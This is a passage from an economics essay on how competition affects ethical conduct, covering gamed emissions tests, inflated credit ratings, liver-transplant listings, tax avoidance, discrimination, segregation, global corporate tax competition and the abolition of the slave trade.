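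Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. Suppose inflating a rating earns an agency an extra $1 million now but carries a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that destroys its future profits. Honesty pays as long as those profits are worth more than $10 million. If new rivals reduce them to $5 million, inflating the rating pays. But Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, so the older agencies had more to lose. Becker and Milbourn reply that the growth came mostly from other products, such as ratings of mortgage securities, and that more competition still lowers profits in a market of any given size.

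*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), an essay on competition law, reports that Moody's chief executive suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise the quality of ratings, though he had an obvious interest in having fewer rivals.

### Moving up the waiting list and hiding profits

Transplant centres compete for donated organs. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder 2010) studies a period when about 6,000 Americans a year received a new liver and more than 2,000 a year died waiting for one. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care went ahead of everyone else on the local waiting list, and the centres had a great deal of discretion over whom to put in intensive care. According to press reports, some of these patients at one Chicago hospital spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver was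 available. New rules then ranked patients by three blood tests, whether or not they were in intensive care.

Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after it, across 50 local areas. In 23 of them, only one centre transplanted livers.

| Share of transplant patients who came from intensive care | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |

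The share of patients in intensive care fell by 12.7 points where centres had local rivals and by 3.4 points where they did not, even though the average patient was slightly sicker after the change. Before the change, intensive-care patients in areas with several centres were also less sick than those elsewhere, and this difference disappeared afterwards. If areas with several centres had used intensive care more because their patients were sicker, their use of it should have stayed high. Snyder warns that the result does not prove causation, because he had no independent source of variation in the number of centres.

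Snyder found no sign that the exaggeration sent livers to the wrong people. Rival centres all seem to have moved their sickest patients up the list, so the patients kept roughly the same places. This resembles a multipolar trap, since hospitals used intensive-care beds for people who did not need them and their patients gained little. A doctor who refused to exaggerate would have left her own patients lower on the list than those of less honest colleagues, so loyalty to patients may have encouraged the dishonesty. Such doctors had good reason to welcome a rule that bound every centre, but Snyder did not ask them whether they did.

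Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2004), in *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?*, found a similar pattern for hearts. Centres facing more competition listed more of their patients in the most severe category.

Tax avoidance differs from these cases because customers do not ask for it. A firm that hides profit pays less tax and has more money to invest in competing with its rivals. In Cai, Liu and Xiao's model (*Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?*), firms hide more profit as competition grows because they lose more customers if they fall behind in investment. This result does not depend on Shleifer's assumption that poorer owners give up less money to be honest.

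To test the model, they used the accounts of more than 20,000 large and medium-sized Chinese industrial firms from 1995 to 2002. They could not observe true profits, so they estimated them by subtracting the cost of materials and other inputs from the value of output. They then examined how closely reported profits followed the estimates. A firm in an industry one standard deviation more competitive than average reported up to 18 percent less profit than an otherwise identical firm in an average industry.

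The main weakness is the estimate of true profit. If it is less accurate in competitive industries, reported profits will follow it less closely there, even if firms there hide no more profit than firms elsewhere. *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Cai and Liu, 2009) used changes in government policy and other statistical methods to deal with such errors, and again found more tax avoidance where competition was stronger. Some of this avoidance may have been legal, since the earlier study did not separate the use of loopholes from fraud.

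Later studies disagree about whether this holds more widely. *Foreign Competition and Tax Avoidance* (Pittman and Podolski, 2020) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in import competition reduced firms' effective tax rates by 9 percent, for example from 25 percent of profits to just under 23. Other research found more avoidance among firms with market power, whose secure profits make avoidance less risky. *Two Faces of Product Market Competition and Tax Avoidance* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that could reconcile these findings. In the model, competition at first increases avoidance, because managers fear the consequences of poor results, but eventually reduces it, because shareholders gain less from saving tax. Competition could therefore increase avoidance in one country and reduce it in another.

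### Who gains and who can see the harm

These breaches all benefit someone inside the transaction at the expense of people outside it, who have trouble detecting them.

| Breach | Who gains | Who pays | Why it is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a polluting car | The driver and the station | People who breathe the air | A mechanic can clear the codes quickly |
| Inflating a credit rating | The rated company and the agency | Investors who rely on it | Defaults are rare and may come years later |
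| Exaggerating a patient's illness | The centre and its patients | Whoever pays for the intensive care, and perhaps other patients | Doctors decide who needs it |
| Hiding profits | The firm | The government and other taxpayers | Outsiders cannot observe true profits |

In the first three cases, the customer benefits directly when a firm breaks the rules, so a rival willing to break them can take business from an honest firm. In the fourth, an honest firm loses money it could have invested. Carmakers can face both pressures. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared emissions on the road with the legal standards and found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

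None of these studies measured anyone's moral preferences. If a station owner never cared about pollution, competition didn't override a preference. A driver who looks for a lenient garage may be like the shopper who buys caged eggs but would pay for cage-free ones if everyone else did too. Or she may want strict tests for everyone except herself, and we can't tell which from the number of lenient passes.

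Rivalry can instead reward honesty when the buyer is the one harmed and soon finds out. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. Investors pay for this advice indirectly and learn fairly quickly whether the forecasts were right. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which supermarkets with more competitors kept their shelves better stocked. Shoppers notice an empty shelf immediately and can go elsewhere.

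However, the people harmed by inaccurate ratings do not always want accurate ones. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because companies want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. An investor who already owns a bond would lose money if an agency downgraded it.

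The number of rivals may also matter. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of agencies that rate insurance companies, in which ratings improved when a second agency joined the first. They suggest that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition. Customers must be able to go elsewhere for a bad reputation to hurt a firm, but the firm's future profits must also be large enough to be worth protecting.

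### What changed conduct

Several of these breaches became less common after the rules became stricter or harder to cheat, without any reduction in the number of competitors. Once liver patients were ranked using blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate, centres could no longer move a patient up the list by using an intensive-care bed. Clearer criteria for the heart list in 1999 had a similar effect, since Scanlon and colleagues no longer found a statistically significant link between competition and severe listings. In New York, allowing one unset indicator instead of two seems to have removed most of the advantage that local competition gave to drivers of newer cars.

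Closer supervision may also help. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of agencies that rate government debt, found that DBRS, a smaller agency, was relatively lenient to gain business. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share. But supervision does not always remove the effect of rivalry. In 2010, New York officials checked every testing station at least once, sometimes undercover, and suspended or revoked 175 licences, yet stations with more rivals still passed more cars.

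Another remedy is to make inspectors independent of the firms they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a system in which plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and the auditors had an incentive to report accurately. Under this system, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as complying fell sharply.

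This is stronger causal evidence than the studies of cars, ratings, livers or taxes, because the trial assigned plants to the new system at random. But it did not vary the number of competing auditors, so it does not show how much of the original dishonesty came from rivalry. An auditor with no rivals could still have faced pressure from the plant that paid him. The reform also changed both who controlled the auditors and what they gained from accuracy, and the results do not show how much each change contributed.

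The plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because truthful reports exposed them to penalties. If so, the reform would achieve much less where the regulator cannot or will not act on what auditors find.

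## Can competition weaken immoral preferences such as discrimination?

An owner who pays extra to avoid hiring women or Black workers has higher costs than his rivals, just like an owner who pays for a safeguard. So if competition can drive out scruples, it should also drive out prejudice.

### Becker's prejudiced employer

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treats prejudice as a "taste for discrimination." *Importing Equality?* (Black and Brainerd, 2004) quotes his definition: a person with such a taste "must act as if he were willing to pay something" to associate with some people instead of others.

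Suppose men and women do a job equally well, but men earn 20 an hour and women 16. Each employer adds to a woman's wage the amount he would pay to avoid hiring her, then hires whoever seems cheaper.

| Employer | Distaste per hour | What a woman seems to cost | Whom he hires | What he actually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprejudiced | 0 | 16 | Women | 16 |
| Mildly prejudiced | 2 | 18 | Women | 16 |
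| Strongly prejudiced | 6 | 22 | Men | 20 |

The strongly prejudiced employer pays 4 more for every hour of work. If he has ten employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, his prejudice costs him 80,000 a year. He can afford this while his profits are high. But if competition lowers prices until firms that hire women only break even, he must hire women too, sell the business or close. Meanwhile, the other firms expand and hire more women, which raises women's wages and narrows the pay gap.

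Nobody in this example has to become less prejudiced. The employer who hires women may not care about fairness either and may only want cheap labour. An employer who thought the pay gap unjust and paid women 20 would have the same costs as the one who hired only men, so competition would threaten both equally.

The pressure also weakens as women's wages rise. Once women earn 19.50, hiring only men costs 0.50 an hour instead of 4. If unprejudiced firms eventually employ all the women at 20, a prejudiced employer can keep an all-male workforce at no cost. Competition would then have equalised pay but left workplaces segregated.

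### Banks, imports and new firms

Becker's model predicts that employers with few competitors will discriminate more. *Sex Discrimination and Product Market Competition* (Ashenfelter and Hannan, 1986) tested this on banks in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In local markets that a few banks dominated, women made up a smaller share of bank employees. Because all the firms were banks, differences between industries can't explain the result. But employers in those markets may also have been more conservative.

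Black and Brainerd avoided some of this difficulty by comparing how 63 American manufacturing industries changed between 1976 and 1993, when imports were rising. In some of these industries, the four largest firms made at least 40 percent of sales in 1977. Firms in these concentrated industries had more profit to spend on prejudice, so new foreign competition should have reduced discrimination more there than in industries that were already competitive. They measured the pay gap that remained between men and women after accounting for education, age and race.

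For every 10-percentage-point rise in imports relative to domestic production, the gap shrank by about 4 points in concentrated industries and widened by about 3 in competitive ones. The estimate for concentrated industries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two estimates probably isn't. Black and Brainerd think the gap widened in competitive industries because imports mainly hurt less-skilled workers, who were more often women. They treat this as a separate effect of trade that would also have occurred in concentrated industries, and attribute the difference between the two estimates to reduced discrimination.

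The overall wage gap between men and women in manufacturing fell by about 14 points over the period. Black and Brainerd calculate that import competition in concentrated industries accounts for about 3.4 of those points, though other effects, including that of imports on less-skilled workers, offset this gain. The gap could also have narrowed because men earned less, rather than because women earned more. Firms with secure profits may share them mostly with male workers, who then lose the most when imports remove those profits. But as imports grew, the share of managers who were women also rose in concentrated industries relative to competitive ones, which a fall in men's pay would not explain. A similar test of the gap between white and non-white men gave no clear result.

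*Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014) provides stronger evidence on race. Between the mid-1970s and 1994, most American states dropped rules that had protected local banks from outside rivals. Loans became cheaper and banks got better at choosing borrowers, which helped people start businesses. Five years after a state changed its rules, about 10 percent more new companies were forming there than before. These companies competed with older ones for customers and workers.

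If employers' prejudice was holding down Black men's wages, the new companies should have raised those wages most where prejudice was strongest. Levine and colleagues estimated how many interracial marriages each state should have had in 1970, given its residents' characteristics, and treated a shortfall as a sign of prejudice. In the more prejudiced half of states, Black men at first earned 21 percent less than white men with similar education and experience. Five years after deregulation, their relative wages had risen by about 7.5 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap. In the other states, the gap was 15 percent at first, and Black men's relative wages rose by 1.4 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

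Black men's relative wages in the more prejudiced states rose only after deregulation, and they rose even within the same occupations and industries. This makes other explanations less likely, though something else might have helped Black men just as those states deregulated. Marriage rates are a crude measure of employers' attitudes, but Levine and colleagues got similar results using surveys of racial attitudes. The contrast is weaker when the data run to 2006, with rises of 6.3 points in the more prejudiced states and 2.8 in the others.

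### Do prejudiced firms close?

*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2010) followed new Austrian firms between 1978 and 2006 to see whether prejudiced employers went out of business or changed their hiring, which wages can't show. It used the share of women among a firm's first employees, compared with the industry average, as a sign of the owner's attitude. The quarter of firms with the lowest share closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle. Firms with the highest share lasted no longer than those in the middle, so only owners who hired unusually few women were at a disadvantage.

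Surviving firms that had started with few women hired more of them over time. In the version published in 2014, Weber and Zulehner also found that prejudiced firms closed faster in more competitive industries. So competition seems to have worked against prejudice through both selection and incentives.

Some of these owners may not have been prejudiced. For much of the period, Austrian law barred women from night shifts and from work in extreme temperatures, and a small firm can hire few women by chance. Counting unprejudiced owners as prejudiced would probably make the measured penalty too small. But an owner who ignores good female applicants may also manage badly in other ways, which would make the measured penalty too large.

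Weber and Zulehner also describe prejudice differently from Becker. In their model, owners overestimate what women cost and underestimate what men cost, and learn the actual costs only from their profits. Competition therefore corrects owners' mistaken beliefs as well as penalizing their preferences. An owner who knows exactly what a safeguard costs and has set money aside for it might last longer than one surprised by his losses.

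Older and more profitable firms may escape the penalty. *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 2002) studied American plants and the firms that owned them. Among plants that faced little competition, those with more women were more profitable, which suggests that employers were paying women less than their work was worth. But the plants that gave up this profit by employing fewer women did not grow more slowly, and less prejudiced firms did not buy them out. Black and Brainerd think the study's five years may have been too short to detect such effects. The plants also had comfortable profits, and a firm with rents can afford to act on its owner's preferences, as Shleifer argued about scruples.

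### When customers or co-workers hold the prejudice

Becker recognised that customers and fellow workers could be prejudiced too, and competition can then reward discrimination. Suppose a shop pays white assistants 20 an hour and equally good Black assistants 16, but white customers spend more when a white assistant serves them, which adds 6 an hour to profit before wages. Even an owner without prejudice earns 2 an hour more by hiring the white assistant. If he refuses to discriminate, he may lose his customers to a shop that does.

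An experiment in Philadelphia, cited by Black and Brainerd, may show discrimination surviving competition. Expensive restaurants were much more likely to give interviews and job offers to men than to women with comparable experience. Restaurants usually have many rivals, so owners could not easily afford to lose money on their own prejudice. Perhaps their customers preferred male waiters, but job offers alone can't show whose preference it was.

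Prejudice among co-workers is more likely to lead to segregation than to unequal pay. Suppose white workers demand higher wages to work beside Black colleagues. An employer can avoid paying the extra by hiring only white workers or only Black workers. As long as Black workers earn less, an all-Black workforce is cheaper, and employers who choose one will bid up Black wages. Competition could therefore close the pay gap without integrating workplaces. It would help Black workers less if white workers kept them from learning a skill the employer needed.

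Households can also produce segregation through their own choices. *The Origins of Urban Segregation in the United States*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, finds little evidence that government action was crucial in creating the first segregated neighbourhoods in American cities. White families who would pay more to live among white neighbours could have created these neighbourhoods by moving. A landlord who disliked segregation would have had little power to stop them.

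### Streetcars and restaurants

In the early twentieth century, many southern cities and states passed laws requiring streetcars to seat Black and white passengers separately. Roback (1986), in *The Political Economy of Segregation*, found that these laws forced companies to change their practices rather than just codifying existing custom. The companies had not started the campaign for segregation, and some resisted it. Roback (Econlib, 2018) writes that the Memphis Street Railway fought the law bitterly and the Houston Electric Railway petitioned the city council to repeal it. In Jacksonville, a Black lawyer leading a court challenge had to deny publicly that his side was in league with the streetcar company.

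Segregation cost these companies money. A car could have empty seats in one section while passengers stood in the other, conductors had to move people who sat in the wrong place, and Black passengers in many cities organised boycotts. The companies may have resisted segregation only to protect their profits, and they gave in, one by one, when defying the government became more expensive than obeying it.

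Streetcars are good evidence that the pursuit of profit can work against prejudice, but weaker evidence about the effect of competition. A streetcar company could often ignore white passengers who wanted separate seating without losing their fares, because they had no rival line to switch to, whereas restaurant customers had more choice.

Many southern restaurants still refused to seat Black customers in 1964, when the Civil Rights Act banned segregation in restaurants, hotels and theatres. Ollie's Barbecue, a family restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, challenged the Act in *Katzenbach v. McClung*, which reached the Supreme Court. The restaurant had refused to serve Black customers in its dining room since it opened in 1927, though it sold them takeaway food and about two-thirds of its 36 employees were Black. A lower court concluded that it would lose a substantial amount of business if it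 had to seat them.

Customers' prejudice would produce this combination. An owner who wanted nothing to do with Black people would not have hired so many of them. Birmingham had long required restaurants to segregate, but by 1964 the owners were asking a court for permission to keep segregating. Elsewhere, owners who considered serving everyone could also face threats and violence, so lost sales were not the only reason to refuse.

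Suppose a restaurant has 100 white diners. If it alone seats Black customers, it gains 30 Black diners but loses 40 white diners to segregated restaurants. If every restaurant has to integrate, Black diners spread across more restaurants, so it gains only 20. But it loses only 10 white diners, who eat at home because they can no longer go to a segregated restaurant.

| | White diners | Black diners | Total |
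|---|---|---|---|
| All restaurants segregate | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| This one alone integrates | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| A law requires all to integrate | 90 | 20 | 110 |

Without a law against segregation, a restaurant owner with no prejudice would segregate, but he would gain from such a law. If he objected to segregation morally, competition with other restaurants would be one reason he practised it anyway. He would be in much the same position as the Staffordshire potters.

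The test for override does not automatically favour the unprejudiced owner, however, because most people in a segregated town might have voted to keep its restaurants segregated. By that test, he and his Black neighbours simply disagreed with the majority. The streetcar laws were also binding rules, and they forced companies to segregate when the companies had found it too expensive to do so by themselves. These laws came at a time when southern states were taking the vote away from most Black citizens. A vote that excludes the people who bear the harm can lead to a worse result than the market would.

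### Why discrimination has declined slowly

Competition sustains preferences that customers pay for and weakens those that only owners hold, whether moral or immoral. Shoppers who pay extra for cage-free eggs keep cage-free farms in business, and diners who pay to sit among white people keep segregated restaurants in business. An owner whose customers won't pay for his kindness or prejudice has to cover the cost himself.

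The evidence on discrimination mostly supports this account, but the effects are modest and slow. The racial pay gap in the more prejudiced states was still large in 1976, twelve years after the Civil Rights Act, and about two-thirds of it remained five years after deregulation. Black and Brainerd cite studies from the 1990s in which men earned 10 to 15 percent more than women with very similar skills and experience.

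Some of these gaps may reflect differences the researchers couldn't measure, such as the quality of schooling, and competition between employers would not remove such gaps. Employers may also judge applicants by the average of their group, which can be unfair without reducing profits. Even prejudices that cost owners money can last. Weber and Zulehner point out that new prejudiced firms keep entering the market, so discrimination can persist even as the individual firms that practise it fail. Other prejudiced firms make enough profit to bear the cost of discriminating, which shrinks as the pay gap narrows.

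Most of these reasons also apply to owners with scruples. People with scruples keep starting businesses, some of them have profits to spare, and small scruples cost little. Becker's critics sometimes treat the survival of prejudice as proof that competition is weaker than economists claim. If they are right, competition should also be too weak to drive every owner who behaves better than his rivals out of business.

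## Do governments lower their standards to attract business?

A binding rule prevents domestic rivals from undercutting a firm that pays for a safeguard, but it does not stop foreign rivals from doing so. The rule also may not last, because governments compete with each other for investment, jobs and taxable profits. A government that cuts its taxes or relaxes its rules may draw firms away from countries that do neither. Critics of globalisation fear that the resulting race to the bottom will leave every country with lower standards than its citizens want.

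Suppose two countries, A and B, each tax company profits at 30 percent. Each has 600 in profits from firms that cannot leave, such as shops and mines. Another 800 in profits goes wherever the rate is lower, or splits equally if the rates are the same. The table shows what each government collects if either cuts its rate to 25 percent.

| | B taxes at 30% | B taxes at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A taxes at 30% | 300, 300 | 180, 350 |
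| A taxes at 25% | 350, 180 | 250, 250 |

Each government collects more at 25 percent whatever the other does, so both cut their rates and, as in the potters' dilemma, both end up worse off, with 250 instead of 300. But the cuts would stop well short of zero. If both countries taxed at 15 percent, each would collect 150, and either could collect more by giving up on the mobile firms and taxing the rest at 30 percent, which would bring in 180.

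A small country has more to gain from a tax cut. If only 50 in profits is tied to it, lowering its rate from 30 to 10 percent costs it 10 in revenue, but attracting the mobile 800 in profits brings in 80. *What do we know about corporate tax competition?* (Devereux and Loretz, 2012) reviewed the research and found that small countries seem to lead the cuts.

The same reasoning applies to labour and environmental rules, but only if firms can move, the rule costs them enough to make moving worthwhile, and voters do not punish the government for relaxing it. Early models of tax competition assumed fully mobile capital and many countries, and predicted a tax rate of zero. Devereux and Loretz note that the data clearly contradict this prediction. A country with a large market or a cluster of related firms can tax companies for an advantage that its rivals cannot offer.

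### Company tax since 1980

The average statutory corporate tax rate, the percentage set by law, fell from 40.18 percent in 1980 to 23.58 percent in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a different set of countries and puts the average at 28.0 percent in 2000, 21.5 percent in 2019 and 21.2 percent in both 2020 and 2026. The fall therefore ended several years before the first countries applied a global minimum tax in 2024. In 2025, eight countries raised their rates and five cut them.

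Falling tax rates do not prove that governments were competing for business. Nobody knows what rates they would have chosen without rivals, and economists disagree about whether to tax income from capital at all. Rates could also move together because voters compare their government with neighboring ones, even if no firm is threatening to leave.

The best evidence comes from the removal of capital controls, which had restricted the movement of money across borders. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 countries between 1982 and 1999. Governments responded to one another's tax rates only where neither side had such controls. The removal of controls explained almost all of the fall in rates that the study's model predicted. If governments had been following a fashion for lower taxes, those with controls should have followed it too.

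*Capital Account Liberalization and Corporate Taxes* (2016) reports that a country's corporate tax rate fell when it lifted its capital controls, and also when other countries lifted theirs. Governments that lifted controls may also have favoured lower taxes for other reasons, but a government's own politics would not explain why its rate fell when other countries lifted their controls.

Most other research agrees that the competition exists. Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and found evidence of competition, though the estimates varied with the methods used. He found no consistent sign that journals had favoured positive results. Researchers agree less about whether competition has intensified. Costa-Font, De-Albuquerque and Doucouliagos (2014), who reviewed a wider range of taxes and included local governments, concluded that it had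 not.

Governments can use low tax rates to attract companies' profits even when factories stay where they are. A company can put its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them, which shifts reported profit to that country. *International Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Beer, de Mooij and Liu, 2018) estimates that setting a country's tax rate one percentage point below other countries' raises the profit companies report there by about 1.5 percent.

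Lower rates have not eliminated company tax revenue, however. These taxes raised an average of 3.5 percent of national income in 2023, according to the OECD, and in low-income countries they rose from 0.8 percent in 2000 to 3.1 percent. The Tax Foundation attributes this partly to governments reducing or abolishing tax reliefs when they cut rates.

EU governments have more recently begun to compete through tax reliefs. The EU Tax Observatory's *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (2025) estimates that cuts in statutory rates lowered the share of profits that companies paid in tax by 0.9 percentage points. Changes to what counts as taxable profit lowered it by another 0.6 points, after allowing for new rules against avoidance. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) puts the combined loss at €16 billion, or 3.5 percent of the tax collected from the companies in its sample.

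### The 15 percent minimum

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The minimum applies in every country where a company operates, after an allowance for payroll and physical assets.

Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving the allowance aside, the company pays 10 less than the minimum. Its home country can collect that 10, and if it does not, other countries where the company operates can. But the low-tax country has first claim if it introduces its own top-up tax. The low rate no longer saves the company anything, so if the country doesn't collect the 10, it only leaves the money to another government. The agreement can therefore work even if some countries would rather stay out.

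By 2025, nine of the 18 countries with rates below 15 percent and six of the 15 with no general company tax had introduced such a top-up tax. GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), an advisers' guide, counts more than 60 countries applying the minimum tax in some form by August 2026.

Several tax havens have gained revenue from the OECD's top-up corporate tax. Guernsey doubled its revenue forecast for 2025 to £88 million, and Bermuda raised its forecast from $188 million to $291 million, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Φορολογικοί παράδεισοι* (2026), a Greek article based on *Financial Times* reporting. Guernsey's finance chief said that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the tax. Ireland expects €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate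 tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). These figures are early, and companies may be staying partly because moving is expensive. But they suggest that some havens kept their taxes low for fear of losing companies to other havens, and could charge more once that threat receded.

The United States withdrew its support for the global minimum tax in January 2025. Congress then drafted a heavy tax on income flowing to countries that applied the minimum tax to American companies, but dropped the proposal after France and Germany accepted American demands. *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the compromise that 147 countries and territories reached in January 2026. Under it, foreign governments can no longer collect the shortfall when an American group pays less than the minimum tax in a third country. The country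 where the profits arise can still apply its own top-up tax, as Hoekstra (2026) confirmed for the European Commission.

The United States has its own minimum tax of 14 percent, but calculates it on a company's average tax rate across all foreign countries. An American company could earn $100 untaxed in one country and $100 taxed at 28 percent in another, and owe nothing more because its average rate is 14 percent. Under the international rules, a European company in the same position would owe up to $15 on the untaxed profits.

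Estimates of the exemption's effect differ. Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption* reports a parliamentary committee's warning that the exemption would cut Britain's yearly revenue from the minimum tax to £1.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* argues that American companies typically already pay more than the minimum, so there was little to collect. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British figure.

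The compromise also lets governments grant some tax breaks without triggering a top-up tax. For example, they can grant breaks worth up to 5.5 percent of a company's payroll or depreciation, so a plant with a payroll of €100 million could receive €5.5 million. Bruegel warns that this could revive the tax competition that the minimum tax was meant to contain, especially among poorer countries, and says nobody has fully assessed the effect.

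Hungary shows how a government can raise its corporate tax rate and still compete for business. It cut the rate from 19 to 9 percent in 2017 and blocked the EU's minimum-tax law for six months in 2022. According to *Félpénz jött be az adóból* (2026) in the business newspaper Világgazdaság, a tax package for 2027 would raise the rate for large companies to 15 percent, but reliefs would leave them paying an average of about 11.25 percent. Other levies, such as the local business tax, also count towards the EU minimum.

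### Labour standards

Governments can weaken workers' protection by changing the law or by not enforcing it. In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) looked for both in 135 countries between 1985 and 2002, using measures of workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike. When other countries' standards fell, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

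This fits the condition about voters, who will notice the repeal of a law more readily than a shortage of inspectors. But countries may also influence one another through political ideas or shared economic crises. This influence works in both directions, so better standards in one country could raise those in another.

Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, examined rules that protect employees from dismissal in richer countries. Weaker rules attracted more investment from American multinationals, particularly the kinds that can move most easily, and governments appeared to undercut one another. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that governments compete over labour standards. They do not show that standards everywhere are falling towards the lowest level, and findings about dismissal rules may not apply to bans on child labour.

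### Moving away from pollution rules

Strict pollution rules push some production abroad. America's Clean Air Act imposed tougher requirements in counties with dirty air, so some firms faced much more regulation than others. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the affected multinationals increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. If these firms were simply looking for the weakest rules, one would expect them to have favoured developing countries, but they did not.

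Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. These effects are large enough to worry a government with many such industries. But Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that pollution control was a small part of most industries' costs, and that the industries where it cost most were also the hardest to move. A cement works, for instance, needs to be near its limestone and customers.

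A factory may relocate even if no government relaxed its rules to attract it. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) compared how strictly American states enforced federal pollution laws to test whether governments relax enforcement to compete for investment. States followed their competitors towards both stricter and weaker enforcement, whereas a race to the bottom would mainly produce weaker enforcement.

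### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how trade can spread strict rules. Exporters must meet the standards of any large market they want to sell in. Once they have paid to redesign a product, making a dirtier version for other markets may save them little. They also have a reason to support strict rules at home, because their less prepared rivals would struggle to meet them.

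He called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set tougher limits than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt them. In 1990, Congress raised the national standards to California's level and again let California go further. The effect also reached Europe. German carmakers sold many cars in America and already knew how to meet its limits, so they had less to fear from strict European rules than French and Italian makers of small cars, who opposed the rules.

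A market's standards for products do not automatically protect people who work in or live near factories abroad. An official in California can measure a car's exhaust, but that test does not cover smoke from the factory that made the car. A large market can, however, refuse goods because of how they were made. From 2015, California applied its rules on hen cages to eggs from other states as well.

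Some evidence suggests a similar effect on labour laws. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied 90 developing countries and found that those exporting to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. The effect on labour practices was weaker.

### What would citizens have chosen?

Governments seem to face more downward pressure on company tax than on pollution rules. Companies can shift profits abroad on paper, but moving a polluting factory is expensive and often saves little. Voters also breathe the dirtier air that weak pollution rules allow, while the cost of a tax cut is spread across the whole budget. A company can normally sell in a high-tax country while reporting much of its profit elsewhere, so tax had no equivalent of the California effect until the minimum tax created one. The comparison is rough, because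 many of the environmental studies measure where firms go, while the best tax studies measure how governments respond.

Whether lower corporate taxes went against citizens' wishes is harder to establish. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 61 percent of American adults said it bothered them a lot that some corporations did not pay their fair share. But the question did not mention that higher corporate taxes can lower wages or raise prices. Devereux and Loretz suggest that politicians may keep corporate tax partly because voters think it is fair and do not see who ultimately pays it.

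The minimum tax is closer to the binding vote that the test for override requires. Governments that had been cutting their rates accepted a common floor, as one would expect if competition had pushed rates lower than they wanted. But governments accepted it, not citizens, and some had little choice once other countries could collect the tax they didn't. The 15 percent floor is also far below the rates of 1980, so it doesn't show that people wanted those rates back. Much of the agreement's appeal was revenue, which a country can want for selfish reasons. Competition overrode a moral preference only to the extent that people would have given something up to make companies pay a fair share, or to fund services for others.

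Labour and environmental rules are more likely to divide people. A worker in a poor country may accept a dirtier or less secure job because the alternative is worse, while a foreign consumer who wants stricter rules would not lose her job if the factory closed. The two disagree, unless the consumer would pay enough to keep the worker employed under the stricter rules. Where workers cannot vote or organise, a government's decision to weaken their protection is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

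## When have moral preferences prevailed over profit?

The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the more than 800,000 people enslaved in British colonies. Foreigners took over the trade Britain gave up, as opponents of the 1807 ban had warned. If Britain gave up a profitable business for moral reasons, and stood by that decision while its rivals expanded, then competition does not always override moral preferences. The example is much weaker evidence if the business was already failing.

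### Was slavery already in decline?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change had decided Britain's abolition of the slave trade, though he credited the abolitionists with brilliant propaganda. In his account, the British sugar colonies had been declining since the American War of Independence. Their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and they grew more sugar than the protected British market could absorb. An essay in The New York Review of Books quotes his conclusion that "overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition".

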